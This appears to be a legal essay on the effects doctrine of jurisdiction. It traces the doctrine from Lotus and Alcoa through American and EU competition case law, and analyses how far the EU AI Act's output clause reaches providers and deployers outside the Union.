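# The effects doctrine of jurisdiction and the reach of the EU AI Act over foreign providers

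## 1909 to 2004: American antitrust law extends to conduct abroad and is then limited

The effects doctrine is one answer to the question in international law of when a state may regulate a foreigner who acts abroad. It allows regulation when the conduct has consequences inside the state's territory. American courts developed the doctrine in antitrust law, the law against cartels and monopolies, where an agreement signed in one country can easily raise prices in another. European competition law later developed its own version, the qualified effects test. The same question now arises under the EU's AI Act, whose output clause covers companies outside the Union when people inside it use what their AI systems produce.

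### The Lotus case and two kinds of jurisdiction

Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's authority to apply its law to persons or conduct. Enforcement jurisdiction is its authority to compel compliance, for example by seizing assets or making an arrest. Kelley (1991), in *The Prescriptive Jurisdictional Reach of U.S. Antitrust Law*, takes the distinction from the Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1987. The Restatement also lists a third kind, the authority of courts to hear a case. A state can have prescriptive jurisdiction without enforcement jurisdiction. For example, its statute can validly cover what a foreign company does at its head office, even though the state's officials are not allowed to enter that office to collect documents.

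The classic authority is the *Lotus* case. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided on the high seas with the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt*, which sank, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the authorities arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and the Turkish ship's captain. A criminal court sentenced Demons to eighty days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds. France and Turkey agreed to take the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. In *The Case of the S.S. Lotus* (1927), France asked the court to rule that only French courts could try Demons and to award 6,000 Turkish pounds in compensation.

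France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law permitting the prosecution. The judges disagreed, in passages that the antitrust casebook chapter *Extraterritoriality* reprints. They said a state needs a permissive rule before it exercises power on another state's territory, including to enforce its laws there. But it may apply its laws and courts at home to acts committed abroad unless a rule forbids it, and international law leaves states "a wide measure of discretion" in doing so.

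The Court also relied on a narrower ground, that many countries' courts treat an offence as committed at home if "one of the constituent elements of the offence, and more especially its effects" occurred there. This principle, called objective territoriality, gives a state jurisdiction over an act begun abroad if part of the act, or its result, occurs in that state. Manslaughter requires a death, and the deaths happened on a Turkish ship, which the Court treated like Turkish territory for this purpose, so both states could try the case.

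*Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore* records that the judges split six to six and the President's casting vote decided the case. But Moore, one of the six dissenters, objected only to the case's link to an article of the Turkish penal code that punished foreigners for harming Turks abroad, so the rest of the reasoning had more support than the tie suggests.

Most international lawyers now disapprove of *Lotus*, according to Serdy (2026), who defends it. States reversed its result for ship collisions in treaties of 1952, 1958 and 1982, which leave prosecution to the flag state of the accused's ship or to the accused's own state. Serdy separates the broad principle, that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit, from the narrow rule that a state may prosecute when an element of the offence occurred on its ship. The narrow rule has more support today. In 2020 an arbitral tribunal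 found that India shared jurisdiction with Italy after Italian marines on a merchant ship shot two Indian fishermen. Modern textbooks list the situations in which a state may regulate conduct abroad, whereas the *Lotus* judges asked only whether anything forbade it. A state that relies on effects thus has a stronger claim to jurisdiction if it can show that part of the wrong happened at home.

### From American Banana to Alcoa

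The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, forbids contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade among the states "or with foreign nations". Congress did not specify where the conspirators had to be.

The Supreme Court first faced that gap in *American Banana Co. v. United Fruit Co.* (1909). American Banana, an Alabama company, had bought a plantation and a half-built railway in Panama. It alleged that United Fruit, a New Jersey company that already dominated the banana trade, had induced Costa Rican soldiers to seize part of the plantation and stop work on the railway. A Costa Rican court then awarded the land to another man, and United Fruit's agents bought it from him. Although both companies were American, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes found it "surprising to hear it argued" that an act of Congress governed what they did in Central America. He wrote that, as a nearly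 universal rule, only the law of the place where someone acts determines whether the act is lawful. For another country to apply its own standards would be unjust and would offend comity, the restraint courts show out of regard for another state's laws and interests. When in doubt, therefore, a court should read a statute as applying only within the legislator's own territory. He added that a foreign court cannot condemn a seizure that Costa Rica had made as a sovereign.

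The position Holmes defended was already outdated in international law. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* post on the case explains that by the late nineteenth century, criminal courts widely accepted that a person who set a force in motion abroad could be prosecuted where it did harm. Holmes kept the old presumption and gave it a new basis in comity. Two years later, in *Strassheim v. Daily*, a criminal case that crossed state lines, he wrote that a state may punish acts committed outside it if they were intended to cause harm within it and did. The Supreme Court then applied the Sherman Act to shipping and railway combinations in 1913 and 1917, and in 1927 to a scheme to monopolise Mexican sisal, a fibre used in binder twine. In each of these cases, though, participants had carried out part of the plan in the United States.

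In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (*Alcoa*), the foreign defendant had made its agreement wholly abroad, with other foreign companies. The government had sued the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) in 1937 and lost at trial. On appeal, the Supreme Court lacked six justices qualified to sit, so it sent the case to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. Judge Learned Hand (1945) wrote the opinion. Much of it concerns Alcoa's monopoly at home, but the part that established the effects doctrine concerns the foreign defendant, Aluminum Limited, a Canadian company that Alcoa's owners had set up in 1928 to hold the group's foreign properties. Hand noted that the two companies were formally separate by the middle of 1931.

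In July 1931 Limited joined French, German, Swiss and British producers in a cartel called the Alliance, which they organised as a Swiss corporation. Each member could produce a quota in proportion to its shares, and the Alliance would buy at a fixed price whatever a member failed to sell. The members soon agreed that imports into the United States did not count towards the quotas. In 1936 they replaced the fixed quotas with a royalty that rose with each member's excess production and, at Limited's instigation, began counting American imports. The judges found that Alcoa had not joined the Alliance, but they still had to decide whether a Canadian company broke American law by agreeing with Europeans, in Europe, on how much aluminium to make.

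The Second Circuit held that it did. Hand called it "settled law" that a state may impose liability, even on foreigners, for conduct abroad "that has consequences within its borders which the state reprehends". He then narrowed this rule by considering two kinds of agreement made abroad. The first kind affects American imports although nobody intended it to. Almost any limit on supply in Europe or South America might do that, and Hand thought the "international complications" of covering such agreements so obvious that Congress could not have meant to cover them. The second kind is intended to affect American imports but has no effect on them. Hand left open whether the Act covered these, but assumed for argument's sake that it did not. This left agreements that the parties intended to affect imports and that did affect them.

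Intent was easy to find, since the members had changed the rules in 1936 expressly to cover American imports, but actual effect was harder to establish. Average imports had risen from about 15 million pounds in 1932–35 to about 33 million between 1936 and early 1938, and the trial judge had concluded that the cartel did no material harm. Hand pointed out that American production had grown faster, from 96 to 262 million pounds, so that imports had fallen from 15.6 to 12.6 per cent of domestic output. He declined to infer anything from either set of figures, leaving it unclear whether the cartel had restricted imports.

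On Hand's own assumption, the government should then have lost. Instead, in what is now the leading case on effects, he presumed the effect and shifted the burden of proof. Once the government had proved intent, Limited had to show that no effect followed. Hand reasoned that a general limit on production will ordinarily reduce supply to every market, and that firms that take the trouble to extend it to a particular market presumably expect it to work there. Limited also had better access to the facts. It had offered no such proof, so Hand concluded that it had violated the Act. Conclusions of law from the case, which the Justice Department has published, give the same grounds for the violation: the cartel intended to restrict imports, and Limited "failed to sustain its burden of proof" that the cartel had not done so.

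### Objections from abroad

International lawyers thought the word "consequences" did little to limit courts, and Kelley collects their main complaints. George Haight wrote in 1954 that the formula made almost unlimited jurisdiction over foreigners possible. R. Y. Jennings argued in 1957 that "effects" makes sense for homicide, where the death is an element of the crime, but becomes "a very slippery slope" when the effect is an economic repercussion several steps removed from the conduct. John Raymond asked in 1967 whether the United States could make it a crime for foreign coffee growers to ship less coffee to America than they had the year before, a reduction that would plainly affect American commerce.

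Kelley defends Hand by arguing that he applied only objective territoriality. *Lotus* allows jurisdiction where a constituent element of the offence occurs at home. The harm that antitrust law forbids is damage to competition, so if a foreign cartel damages competition in the American market, an element of the offence has occurred there. Kelley calls this a "substantive anticompetitive effect" and would require actual proof of it. The opinion gives him some support, because Hand refused to treat the volume of the cartel's imports alone as an effect. Kelley's requirement of "actual proof" is harder to reconcile with the outcome, because the defendant lost for lack of evidence in its favour.

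Raymond's example of the coffee growers is also harder to answer than Kelley allows. A legislature decides the elements of an offence. If Congress made it an offence to ship too little coffee, the shortfall in American ports would be one of the elements, as Raymond observed, and would satisfy a purely formal test of objective territoriality. Kelley avoids this result by requiring the effect to be anticompetitive. That limit comes from the subject of antitrust law, so it leaves open what would limit a statute on another subject.

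Foreign governments responded more practically with blocking statutes, which forbid or hinder compliance with another state's orders. American plaintiffs often needed documents, witnesses and assets abroad, where American courts had no enforcement jurisdiction, and foreign parliaments could block access to them. The dispute intensified during litigation over an alleged international uranium cartel. Britain, Canada, Australia and South Africa filed briefs against American jurisdiction, and a federal appeals court accused them of having "subserviently" presented the defendants' case. Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 allowed ministers to forbid firms from obeying foreign trade measures or handing over documents. It also barred British courts from enforcing awards of multiple damages, such as the triple damages that private plaintiffs can win under American antitrust law, and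 let British businesses that had paid such an award sue to recover the part that exceeded compensation. Australia and Canada passed similar laws.

### Balancing interests: Timberlane

American judges had meanwhile begun to look for limits of their own. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, made the first serious attempt in *Timberlane Lumber Co. v. Bank of America* (1976). Timberlane, an Oregon partnership, wanted to mill lumber in Honduras and ship it to the United States. It tried to take over the assets of a failing Honduran mill, in which a Bank of America subsidiary held a creditor's interest. The bank refused to sell its interest, which eventually passed to a man who had a Honduran court seize the assets, and the seizure shut down Timberlane's operation. Timberlane alleged a conspiracy to protect Honduran lumber companies that the bank financed.

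Judge Herbert Choy called the effects test "incomplete because it fails to consider other nations' interests". As the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2022) post on *Timberlane* recounts, he thought it could err both ways, letting in cases that comity should keep out and dismissing others that comity gave no reason to refuse. He told courts to weigh a list of factors, which he drew from a 1958 book by the law professor Kingman Brewster:

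- the degree of conflict with foreign law or policy
- the nationality of the parties and where they do business
- how far either state could expect to secure compliance
- the relative importance of effects in the United States and elsewhere
- whether the defendants meant to harm American commerce
- whether they could foresee that harm
- the relative importance of conduct in the United States and abroad

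Several other appeals courts adopted *Timberlane*'s balancing test. The Restatement of 1987 went further and presented a similar test as a rule of international law, although it cited almost no state practice outside the United States. The federal appeals court in Washington had objected in 1984 that judges cannot weigh their own country's interests neutrally against another's. The test was also slow and unpredictable. *Timberlane* went back to the trial court, which declined jurisdiction in October 1983, seven years after Choy's opinion.

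### Thresholds: the 1982 Act, Hartford Fire and Empagran

Congress set a fixed rule in the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982. The Sherman Act does not apply to conduct involving foreign commerce unless the conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable" effect on commerce within the United States, on its import trade or on an American exporter's business, and that effect gives rise to a claim under the Sherman Act. The exclusion does not cover import commerce itself, so a cartel that sells directly into the American market, as the aluminium producers did, remains subject to the test the courts had developed.

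The Supreme Court restated that test in *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993). Nineteen states and private plaintiffs alleged that American insurers and London reinsurers (firms that insure insurers) had conspired to force changes in the liability cover sold in the United States. They alleged, for example, that the reinsurers had agreed to withhold reinsurance for certain pollution risks. The reinsurers answered that comity required dismissal because British law regulated their market and allowed their conduct. The majority held that the Sherman Act covers foreign conduct that was "meant to produce", and did produce, "some substantial effect" in the United States, which is Hand's test with the word "substantial" added. It would not dismiss on comity grounds without a "true conflict", meaning that foreign law requires what American law prohibits. British law permitted the reinsurers'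 conduct but did not require it, so they could have obeyed both countries' laws.

Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting for four justices, would have weighed the interests of both states, as the 1987 Restatement did. On that approach, Britain's close regulation of its own reinsurance market counted heavily against applying American law. The majority's definition leaves little room for comity, because a state's deliberate choice to allow a practice is also a policy, and under *Hartford Fire* that policy carries no weight. Scalia later turned against balancing, as the Transnational Litigation Blog notes, and called case-by-case adjustment "a recipe for endless litigation and confusion".

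In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004), the Supreme Court interpreted the second half of the 1982 Act. Vitamin manufacturers had fixed prices around the world, including in the United States. The plaintiffs included distributors from Ukraine, Australia, Ecuador and Panama who had bought their vitamins outside the country. They argued that they could sue in an American court because the cartel had also harmed American buyers. The Court disagreed, on the assumption that the higher prices abroad were independent of those in the United States. It held that the effect on American commerce had to give rise to the plaintiff's own claim. Justice Stephen Breyer's opinion used comity to interpret the statute. He saw little reason for American law to displace another country's judgment about how to protect its own customers. Germany, Canada and other governments had warned that American triple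 damages would discourage cartel members from confessing to foreign authorities in return for leniency. But the Court refused to have judges weigh such interests in each case, because it found that approach "too complex to prove workable".

The distributors then argued that the cartel could not have kept prices high abroad without also keeping them high in America, since traders would otherwise have resold cheap American vitamins elsewhere. In 2005 the appeals court in Washington rejected that argument as well, and required the American effect to be the direct cause of the foreign loss.

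Some lower courts still balance comity factors when American and foreign law truly conflict, as the Second Circuit did in dismissing a price-fixing claim against Chinese makers of vitamin C. The Restatement (Fourth) of 2018, however, dropped the claim that international law requires case-by-case balancing. It is settled in American law that effects at home can justify regulating a foreigner's conduct abroad, but only if they are substantial and, outside import trade, also direct, reasonably foreseeable and the source of the claim before the court.

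## 1972 to 2026: European competition law moves from implementation to qualified effects

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition "within the internal market", and Article 102 forbids a dominant company from abusing its position there. Like the Sherman Act, neither article specifies where the companies have to be. The European Commission, the EU's executive, investigates companies and fines them. They can challenge its decisions before the General Court and then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. In its leading cases from 1972 onwards, the Court of Justice upheld the Commission's power over foreign companies by pointing to something they had done inside the common market. It first accepted in 2017 that effects alone were enough.

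### Dyestuffs and Wood Pulp: acts inside the common market

*ICI v Commission* (1972), known as *Dyestuffs*, arose after the Commission fined dye makers for coordinating price increases. One was Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a company from Britain, which did not join the European Community, the EU's predecessor, until the following year. *The Mirage of Territoriality* (Blažo, 2025) recounts ICI's argument that the Commission could fine only its subsidiaries in the common market. The Court answered that the companies' separate legal personality could not "outweigh the unity of their conduct on the market". It treated the parent and its subsidiaries as a single undertaking, so ICI had itself acted in the common market. This theory could not cover a foreign company that exported to the common market but had no subsidiary there.

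Exporters of that kind were among the companies in *Ahlström v Commission* (1988), the Court of Justice of the European Union case better known as *Wood Pulp*. In December 1984 the Commission had fined pulp producers, including Finnish, American and Canadian companies, for coordinating the prices they announced to European customers each quarter and the prices they charged. By its count, the practices affected two-thirds of shipments and 60 per cent of consumption in the Community. The Commission justified its jurisdiction in terms close to Hand's in *Alcoa*, saying that the effect on prices was "not only substantial but intended". The producers replied that international law does not let the Community regulate conduct abroad merely because it has economic effects at home, and that in *Dyestuffs* the Court had declined to adopt the effects doctrine.

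The Court upheld jurisdiction without deciding whether the producers were right about effects. It divided an infringement into two elements, forming an agreement and implementing it. If the place of formation decided which law applied, the Court reasoned, companies would have "an easy means of evading" European law. The decisive place was therefore where they implemented the agreement. The producers had done this in the Community by selling to customers there at coordinated prices, and it did not matter whether they sold through subsidiaries, agents or branches. The Court concluded that the Community was exercising ordinary territorial jurisdiction.

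This implementation test resembles the narrower ground in *Lotus*, because part of the offence takes place at home. Unlike an effects test, it requires the Commission to identify an act by the companies, such as a sale, and not only harm to the market. This distinction helped KEA, an association of American pulp exporters that was one of the applicants. KEA had recommended prices to its members, but the Court annulled the decision against it because it had played no separate part in implementing them.

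KEA's members also objected that the fines interfered with the American policy of promoting exports, under which the Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918 exempts export associations from American antitrust law. The Court replied that the Act permits export cartels but does not require them, so the producers could have obeyed both legal systems. It added that the American authorities had raised no objection when the Commission consulted them. Some Canadian producers relied on comity, but the Court dismissed their argument in one sentence as another challenge to the jurisdiction it had already upheld. Five years later the US Supreme Court took much the same view of conflicting laws in *Hartford Fire*. Britain intervened on the Commission's side, although its own 1980 Act had obstructed American antitrust judgments.

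*Wood Pulp* left some foreign conduct uncovered. Suppose the only makers of an industrial chemical are all in Asia, sell nothing in the EU, and agree never to supply European factories. The factories would have to cut production at once, as the makers could easily predict. An effects test would cover this boycott, but the implementation test probably would not, because the companies do nothing in the EU. A lawyer could argue that refusing to supply a market implements a boycott there, but the finding in *Wood Pulp* depended on actual sales.

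### Gencor: a merger in South Africa

The General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, applied an effects test in *Gencor v Commission* (1999). Gencor, a South African mining company, planned to combine its platinum business in South Africa with Lonrho's, and the Commission prohibited the merger. Gencor argued that the EU's merger regulation did not apply. The regulation's preamble mentions foreign companies with "substantial operations" in the Community, but the court refused to treat them as a requirement. On Blažo's reading, the court could not use the implementation test because the companies would have carried out the merger in South Africa.

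The court held instead that international law justifies applying the regulation when it is foreseeable that a merger will have an immediate and substantial effect in the Community. This qualified effects test excludes effects that are remote, trivial or unforeseeable. The US Congress had adopted similar wording in 1982.

Companies have fewer ways to avoid the test when they merge than when they form a cartel because, as Blažo points out, they can keep a price-fixing agreement out of Europe but cannot exclude Europe from a merger.

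### Intel: chips delivered in China

*Gencor* was a lower court's judgment about mergers. The Court of Justice had not decided whether effects alone could justify jurisdiction over other kinds of anticompetitive conduct. It decided that question in a case about Intel, the American chip maker. The Commission had fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its dominant position in x86 processors. The Commission found that between 2002 and 2007 Intel had given Dell, HP, NEC and Lenovo rebates on condition that they bought all or almost all of their processors of this type from Intel. It also found that Intel had paid computer makers to delay, cancel or restrict products containing chips from its rival, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD).

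The Court of Justice of the European Union considered jurisdiction over one part of this conduct in *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017). That part was Intel's 2006 and 2007 agreements with Lenovo, a Chinese company, on processors for delivery in China. Intel said it had sold Lenovo nothing in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The processors could affect competition there only through the laptops that Lenovo chose to sell. The General Court had nevertheless upheld jurisdiction based on qualified effects and, for completeness, on implementation.

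Intel argued that the case law allowed only the implementation test. The Court of Justice rejected this argument. It explained that Articles 101 and 102 aim to prevent companies from limiting competition in the internal market, and that *Wood Pulp* had adopted the implementation test to stop companies from evading those rules by making their agreements elsewhere. The Court reasoned that the qualified effects test "pursues the same objective" because it covers conduct outside the EU that is liable to harm competition inside it.

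The Court's answer was brief for an objection that foreign companies had been raising for decades. The two tests' shared purpose explains why the EU would want the qualified effects test, but it does not show that other states accept it, and the Court cited no state practice. Because the Court accepted that test, it did not review the General Court's view that Intel had also implemented the Lenovo agreements in Europe.

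Intel argued in the alternative that the agreements failed the qualified effects test. It cited *InnoLux*, a 2014 judgment in which the General Court considered the link to the internal market too weak when companies first sell components to unrelated buyers outside the EEA.

The Court of Justice held that probable effects on competition are enough to make an effect foreseeable. Foreseeability concerns what a company could expect when it acted, so the Commission does not have to show an actual effect, which Hand's test in *Alcoa* required. Intel had paid for the worldwide postponement of certain computer models, which the manufacturer had planned to sell in a region made up of Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Since the EEA is a very important part of that region, the plan was enough to show at least a potential effect in the EEA. Intel suggested that all the computers might have been meant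 for the rest of the region, but offered nothing to support this.

The effect could also be immediate even though it reached European customers through Lenovo, because Intel's strategy was to ensure that no Lenovo notebook with an AMD processor would be available anywhere, including in the EEA.

Finally, Intel argued that the agreements affected too few products to have a substantial effect. The Court answered that it had to consider a company's conduct "as a whole". Intel did not dispute on appeal that the Lenovo agreements belonged to an overall strategy to shut AMD out of the most important sales channels. Judging each agreement separately would lead to "an artificial fragmentation" of that strategy into pieces, any of which might escape the EU's jurisdiction.

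Advocate General Nils Wahl took a narrower approach in his non-binding opinion of October 2016. According to *The Court of Justice Judgment on Intel* (Neven, 2017), a set of slides by an economist, Wahl would have examined implementation first. Neven found it hard to see how Intel could meet that test when its chips reached Europe only through another company's sales. On qualified effects, Neven thought the relevant question was whether Intel's conduct towards Lenovo had contributed significantly to excluding AMD, with consequences in the EEA, and that it was not enough that Lenovo sold many notebooks there. He criticised the Court for ignoring the marginal effect of Intel's conduct.

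His criticism shows how far the words "as a whole" weaken the requirement of a substantial effect. If Intel's dealings with Dell and HP did serious harm in Europe, any further agreement in the same strategy satisfies the requirement, however little it adds. The Court was right that a company could otherwise divide a harmful campaign into contracts that are each too small to count. But the Commission could prevent that by adding up the effects of all the foreign agreements. The risk of fragmentation does not justify EU regulation of an agreement that adds almost nothing to the harm, even when combined with others like it.

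Intel lost its challenge to jurisdiction but won on other grounds. In October 2024 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of both the Commission's decision on the rebates and the €1.06 billion fine.

### The airfreight judgments of 2026

On 26 February 2026 the Court of Justice delivered thirteen judgments about a cartel among cargo airlines. Between December 1999 and February 2006 the airlines coordinated fuel and security surcharges and refused to pay commission on the surcharges to freight forwarders, the companies that arrange transport for those shipping goods. According to the Court's press release *Airfreight cartel* (2026), the Commission first imposed fines of about €790 million in 2010. The General Court annulled that decision because its reasoning was contradictory, and in 2017 the Commission adopted a new one with fines of €776 million.

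The dispute about jurisdiction concerned cargo flown into the EEA from other countries. The Commission considered that it had met both the implementation test and the qualified effects test. According to *Opinion of Advocate General Rantos* (2024), one of its grounds for finding implementation was that the airlines performed part of each inbound service within the EEA. The airlines contested this finding because they had made almost all the sales elsewhere. The General Court upheld jurisdiction on qualified effects alone, without deciding whether the implementation test was met.

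The airlines argued that the qualified effects test shows only whether international law permits the EU to act, and that the Commission must also prove implementation to have power under EU law (Macfarlanes, *Final boarding call*). The Court of Justice disagreed and held that the tests are alternatives (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Monthly Case Law Digest*, 2026). In *Intel*, the General Court had also found implementation, but it made no such finding in the airlines' case, so jurisdiction there depended on qualified effects alone.

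In its appeal, Lufthansa challenged the effects themselves. It described a long chain in which the airlines raise surcharges, the total price of freight rises, forwarders charge shippers more, and the price of goods in Europe eventually goes up. Lufthansa called this a mere "knock-on effect" and warned that reasoning from causation would set no clear limit on jurisdiction in long international supply chains.

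The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 26 February 2026* accepts the chain from price-fixing to higher import prices as sufficient. Experience shows that price-fixing raises prices. Freight is a variable cost for forwarders, so they would normally pass on an increase, and the price of imported goods includes the cost of transporting them. A loss is foreseeable if cartel members should reasonably expect it from practical experience, but not if it results from "an entirely extraordinary train of events". The General Court therefore did not have to check whether forwarders or shippers had actually passed on the higher costs. Their involvement also did not make the effect less immediate, because they were responding to the cartel as a market normally does.

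After these judgments, an effect can be "immediate" even if it passes through other companies. This strengthens Lufthansa's warning about supply chains, because most increases in the price of an input eventually affect someone in Europe. Limiting jurisdiction therefore depends more on the requirement that the effect be substantial, but the Court set no minimum size. The General Court had considered the seriousness of price-fixing, how widely and for how long the airlines applied the surcharges, and the surcharges' share of the freight price. Lufthansa put the fuel surcharge at only about 10 per cent of what forwarders paid.

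After establishing jurisdiction, the Commission must still prove an infringement by showing that the companies' conduct had the object or effect of restricting competition within the internal market. Proving such an effect would require evidence about the relevant market and about what would have happened without the cartel, and the jurisdictional test requires neither. Macfarlanes calls the jurisdictional threshold "relatively low". But the judgments avoid the most contested part of *Intel*. The coordination of inbound freight met the test on its own, so the Commission did not need to rely on the effects of the worldwide cartel as a whole.

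Several airlines said that foreign governments had made them coordinate their surcharges. The Court repeated that companies escape liability only if they prove that foreign law required their conduct, not merely encouraged or facilitated it. SAS had succeeded on this ground before the General Court for flights from Thailand, where the aviation department itself had set the surcharge rate. The Court of Justice dismissed the other airlines' appeals and reduced SAS's fine because of errors in its calculation.

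### International law as a limit on the EU

The two tests also restrict the EU, because it is bound by customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow as a matter of obligation. When a state exceeds its jurisdiction, usually only another state can complain. Blažo explains that under EU law private parties can also complain, because the EU's courts can annul an act of an EU institution that breaches customary law. The pulp producers and the airlines relied on this remedy when they challenged the Commission's decisions.

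The limit also applies to legislation, including the AI Act. In *Air Transport Association of America* (2011), American airlines challenged a directive that brought aviation into the EU's emissions trading system. Airlines had to surrender allowances for the emissions of an entire flight to or from an EU airport, including the part outside European airspace. They argued that this infringed other states' sovereignty over their own airspace and the freedom of the high seas. The Court of Justice examined the directive against those principles, though only for manifest errors, and upheld it. It reasoned that an aircraft landing at or departing from an EU airport is physically in a member state and fully subject to its jurisdiction, so the EU could require airlines using its airports to surrender allowances for the whole flight.

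Blažo sees this as the Court's usual response to complaints about extraterritorial reach, in which it looks for a territorial link and treats the regulation as territorial. The aircraft's presence supplied that link, so the judges did not have to decide whether the climate effects of emissions abroad would have been enough.

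## 2016 to 2026: The AI Act's reach over foreign providers and its enforcement

Articles 101 and 102 left it to the courts to decide which foreign companies EU competition law covers, but the EU's laws on digital technology specify which foreign companies they cover. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 covers a company with no establishment in the Union if it handles personal data while offering goods or services to people there or monitoring their behaviour there. To count as offering, the company must show some sign that it envisages European customers, so a website that Europeans can merely open is not enough. The Digital Services Act of 2022, which regulates online platforms and other intermediaries, requires a "substantial connection" to the Union, which a foreign service has if it has many users relative to a member state's population or directs its activities at a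 member state.

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices, sets detailed duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and requires transparency about chatbots and AI-generated content. Separate rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which companies build into many systems. Most of the foreign companies the Act covers fall under it because they do business in Europe, but one clause extends it to some that do not.

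### Article 2 and the word "intended"

The Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or model and market it under their own name, from deployers, who use a system professionally. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, which reproduces the amended text, Article 2(1)(a) covers providers anywhere in the world that put a system into service in the Union or place a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, meaning that they make it available there for the first time. Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers in the Union. Article 2(1)(c), the output clause, adds providers and deployers outside the Union "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

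Recital 22, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, addresses legislators' concern that companies could circumvent the Act. The European Commission's *Recital 22* page gives the example of a company in the Union that hires a company abroad for work involving a high-risk AI system. The contractor receives data from the Union, runs the system abroad and sends back the output, so nobody markets or uses the system in the Union. To prevent this and protect people in the Union, the recital would apply the Act to foreign companies whose output "is intended to be used in the Union" (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu).

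Article 2(1)(c), the output clause, omits the word "intended", so read literally it can cover a company that never tried to reach Europe. Bartylla's *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* recounts that the European Parliament proposed putting the word in the article, but the final negotiations left it only in the recital. A recital can help a court interpret an article but is not itself binding. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope*, by the White & Case lawyers Hickman and Harper, contrasts the result with the GDPR, under which a foreign company must have aimed some activity at the EU.

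### A job applicant and a logo

Suppose a company outside the EU uses an AI system at its head office to rank applicants for a job in Spain. The Act's literal text does not settle whether it applies. The managers read the ranking outside the EU, which suggests that they use the output there, but they use it to fill a job in Spain.

Bartylla considers and rejects the intuitive answer that output is used wherever it puts someone at risk. He proposes three steps instead:

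1. If a system controls a physical environment, its output is used where that environment is.
2. If another EU law already covers the activity and addresses essentially similar risks, that law's international scope decides the matter.
3. Only if neither step applies does the location of the affected person decide.

The ranking falls under the second step because EU anti-discrimination law regulates employment decisions. That law would normally govern hiring for a job in Spain, so the Act would cover the head office.

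Bartylla defends the second step partly by arguing that other EU laws already balance protection against cross-border business. Banking law, for example, exempts relationships that only the customer initiated, and nothing suggests that the AI Act was meant to disturb this balance. He also relies on Article 2(1)(g), which applies the Act to affected persons in the Union. Parliament's draft limited that provision to systems marketed or put into service in the Union, so it did not bring in more foreign companies. He argues that this limit would have been pointless if the affected person's location decided every case under the output clause. This argument is weaker, since the final text dropped Parliament's limit. His test would make the output clause more predictable, but that clause, Article 2(1)(c), does not refer to other EU laws, and a court could decline to read them into it.

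Under the qualified effects test from competition law, the effect of the ranking is foreseeable and immediate, but whether it is substantial depends on what the court measures. One vacancy is trivial for the Spanish labour market, but unlawful discrimination is a serious wrong to the applicant. *Intel* and the airfreight judgments concern harm to competition and do not establish how to measure harm to an individual's rights.

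The Act's reach is harder to defend in Hickman and Harper's example. A British graphic design company uses a commercial image generator to make a logo for a customer in Morocco, who later opens an office in France and uses the logo there. On a literal reading, the Act applies because the design company is a deployer and the logo is output used in the Union. On that reading, it would apply even if the customer had broken a contract forbidding use in the EU.

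Bartylla's third step initially gives the same result, because he assigns systems under the Act's transparency rules to that step and the people who see the logo are in France. He would then apply the recital's intent requirement to the deployer, though he thinks knowledge of the European use should suffice. The design company didn't know of that use, so it would fall outside the Act. Bartylla also argues from proportionality, a principle in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, that the clause should not apply to a provider that has done everything reasonable to keep its system's output out of the EU, such as displaying warnings. Otherwise, the provider would be liable for other people's actions. His argument concerns providers, but the same reasoning would protect a design company that had forbidden European use in its contract. The qualified effects test would also exclude the company,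 since one logo has no substantial effect in the Union.

Even if the Act covers the design company, the company has few duties under it. It would not have to label the logo, which is not a deepfake. It would mainly have to support its staff's understanding of AI, a duty that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) relaxed because of the burden on smaller firms. The provider of the image generator must also mark its output in a machine-readable way. The head office in the first example has more duties because recruitment is a high-risk use. Once the high-risk rules apply, it will have to arrange human oversight and tell applicants that it is using the system. The literal reading is therefore less burdensome for most companies than its breadth suggests, although a company still has to find out whether it is covered and which duties it has.

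### Does the clause rest on effects?

The output clause shares its purpose with the effects doctrine. According to its recital, the clause is meant to prevent evasion, which was also the Court of Justice's reason for accepting qualified effects in *Intel*, and to protect people in the Union from systems that operate elsewhere. The clause can also reach a foreign company that has done nothing in Europe. The producers in *Wood Pulp* at least sold pulp there, whereas the British designer's only link to France is its customer's later decision.

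The clause, however, makes jurisdiction depend on use of the output inside the Union and does not require harm. It applies to a ranking of applicants whether the ranking is accurate or discriminatory. The legal scholar Joanne Scott uses the term "territorial extension" for EU laws that apply because of a link to the Union's territory but take account of conduct abroad, such as the emissions trading rules for flights to and from European airports. If use of the output is such a link, jurisdiction under the clause does not depend on the effects doctrine.

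The clause also lacks the limits that make an effects test "qualified". It sets no minimum size and applies even if the company could not foresee the use. The EU's 2012 regulation on derivatives (financial contracts such as swaps) does include such limits. It covers certain contracts between two foreign parties if they have a "direct, substantial and foreseeable effect within the Union", or if covering them is necessary to prevent evasion.

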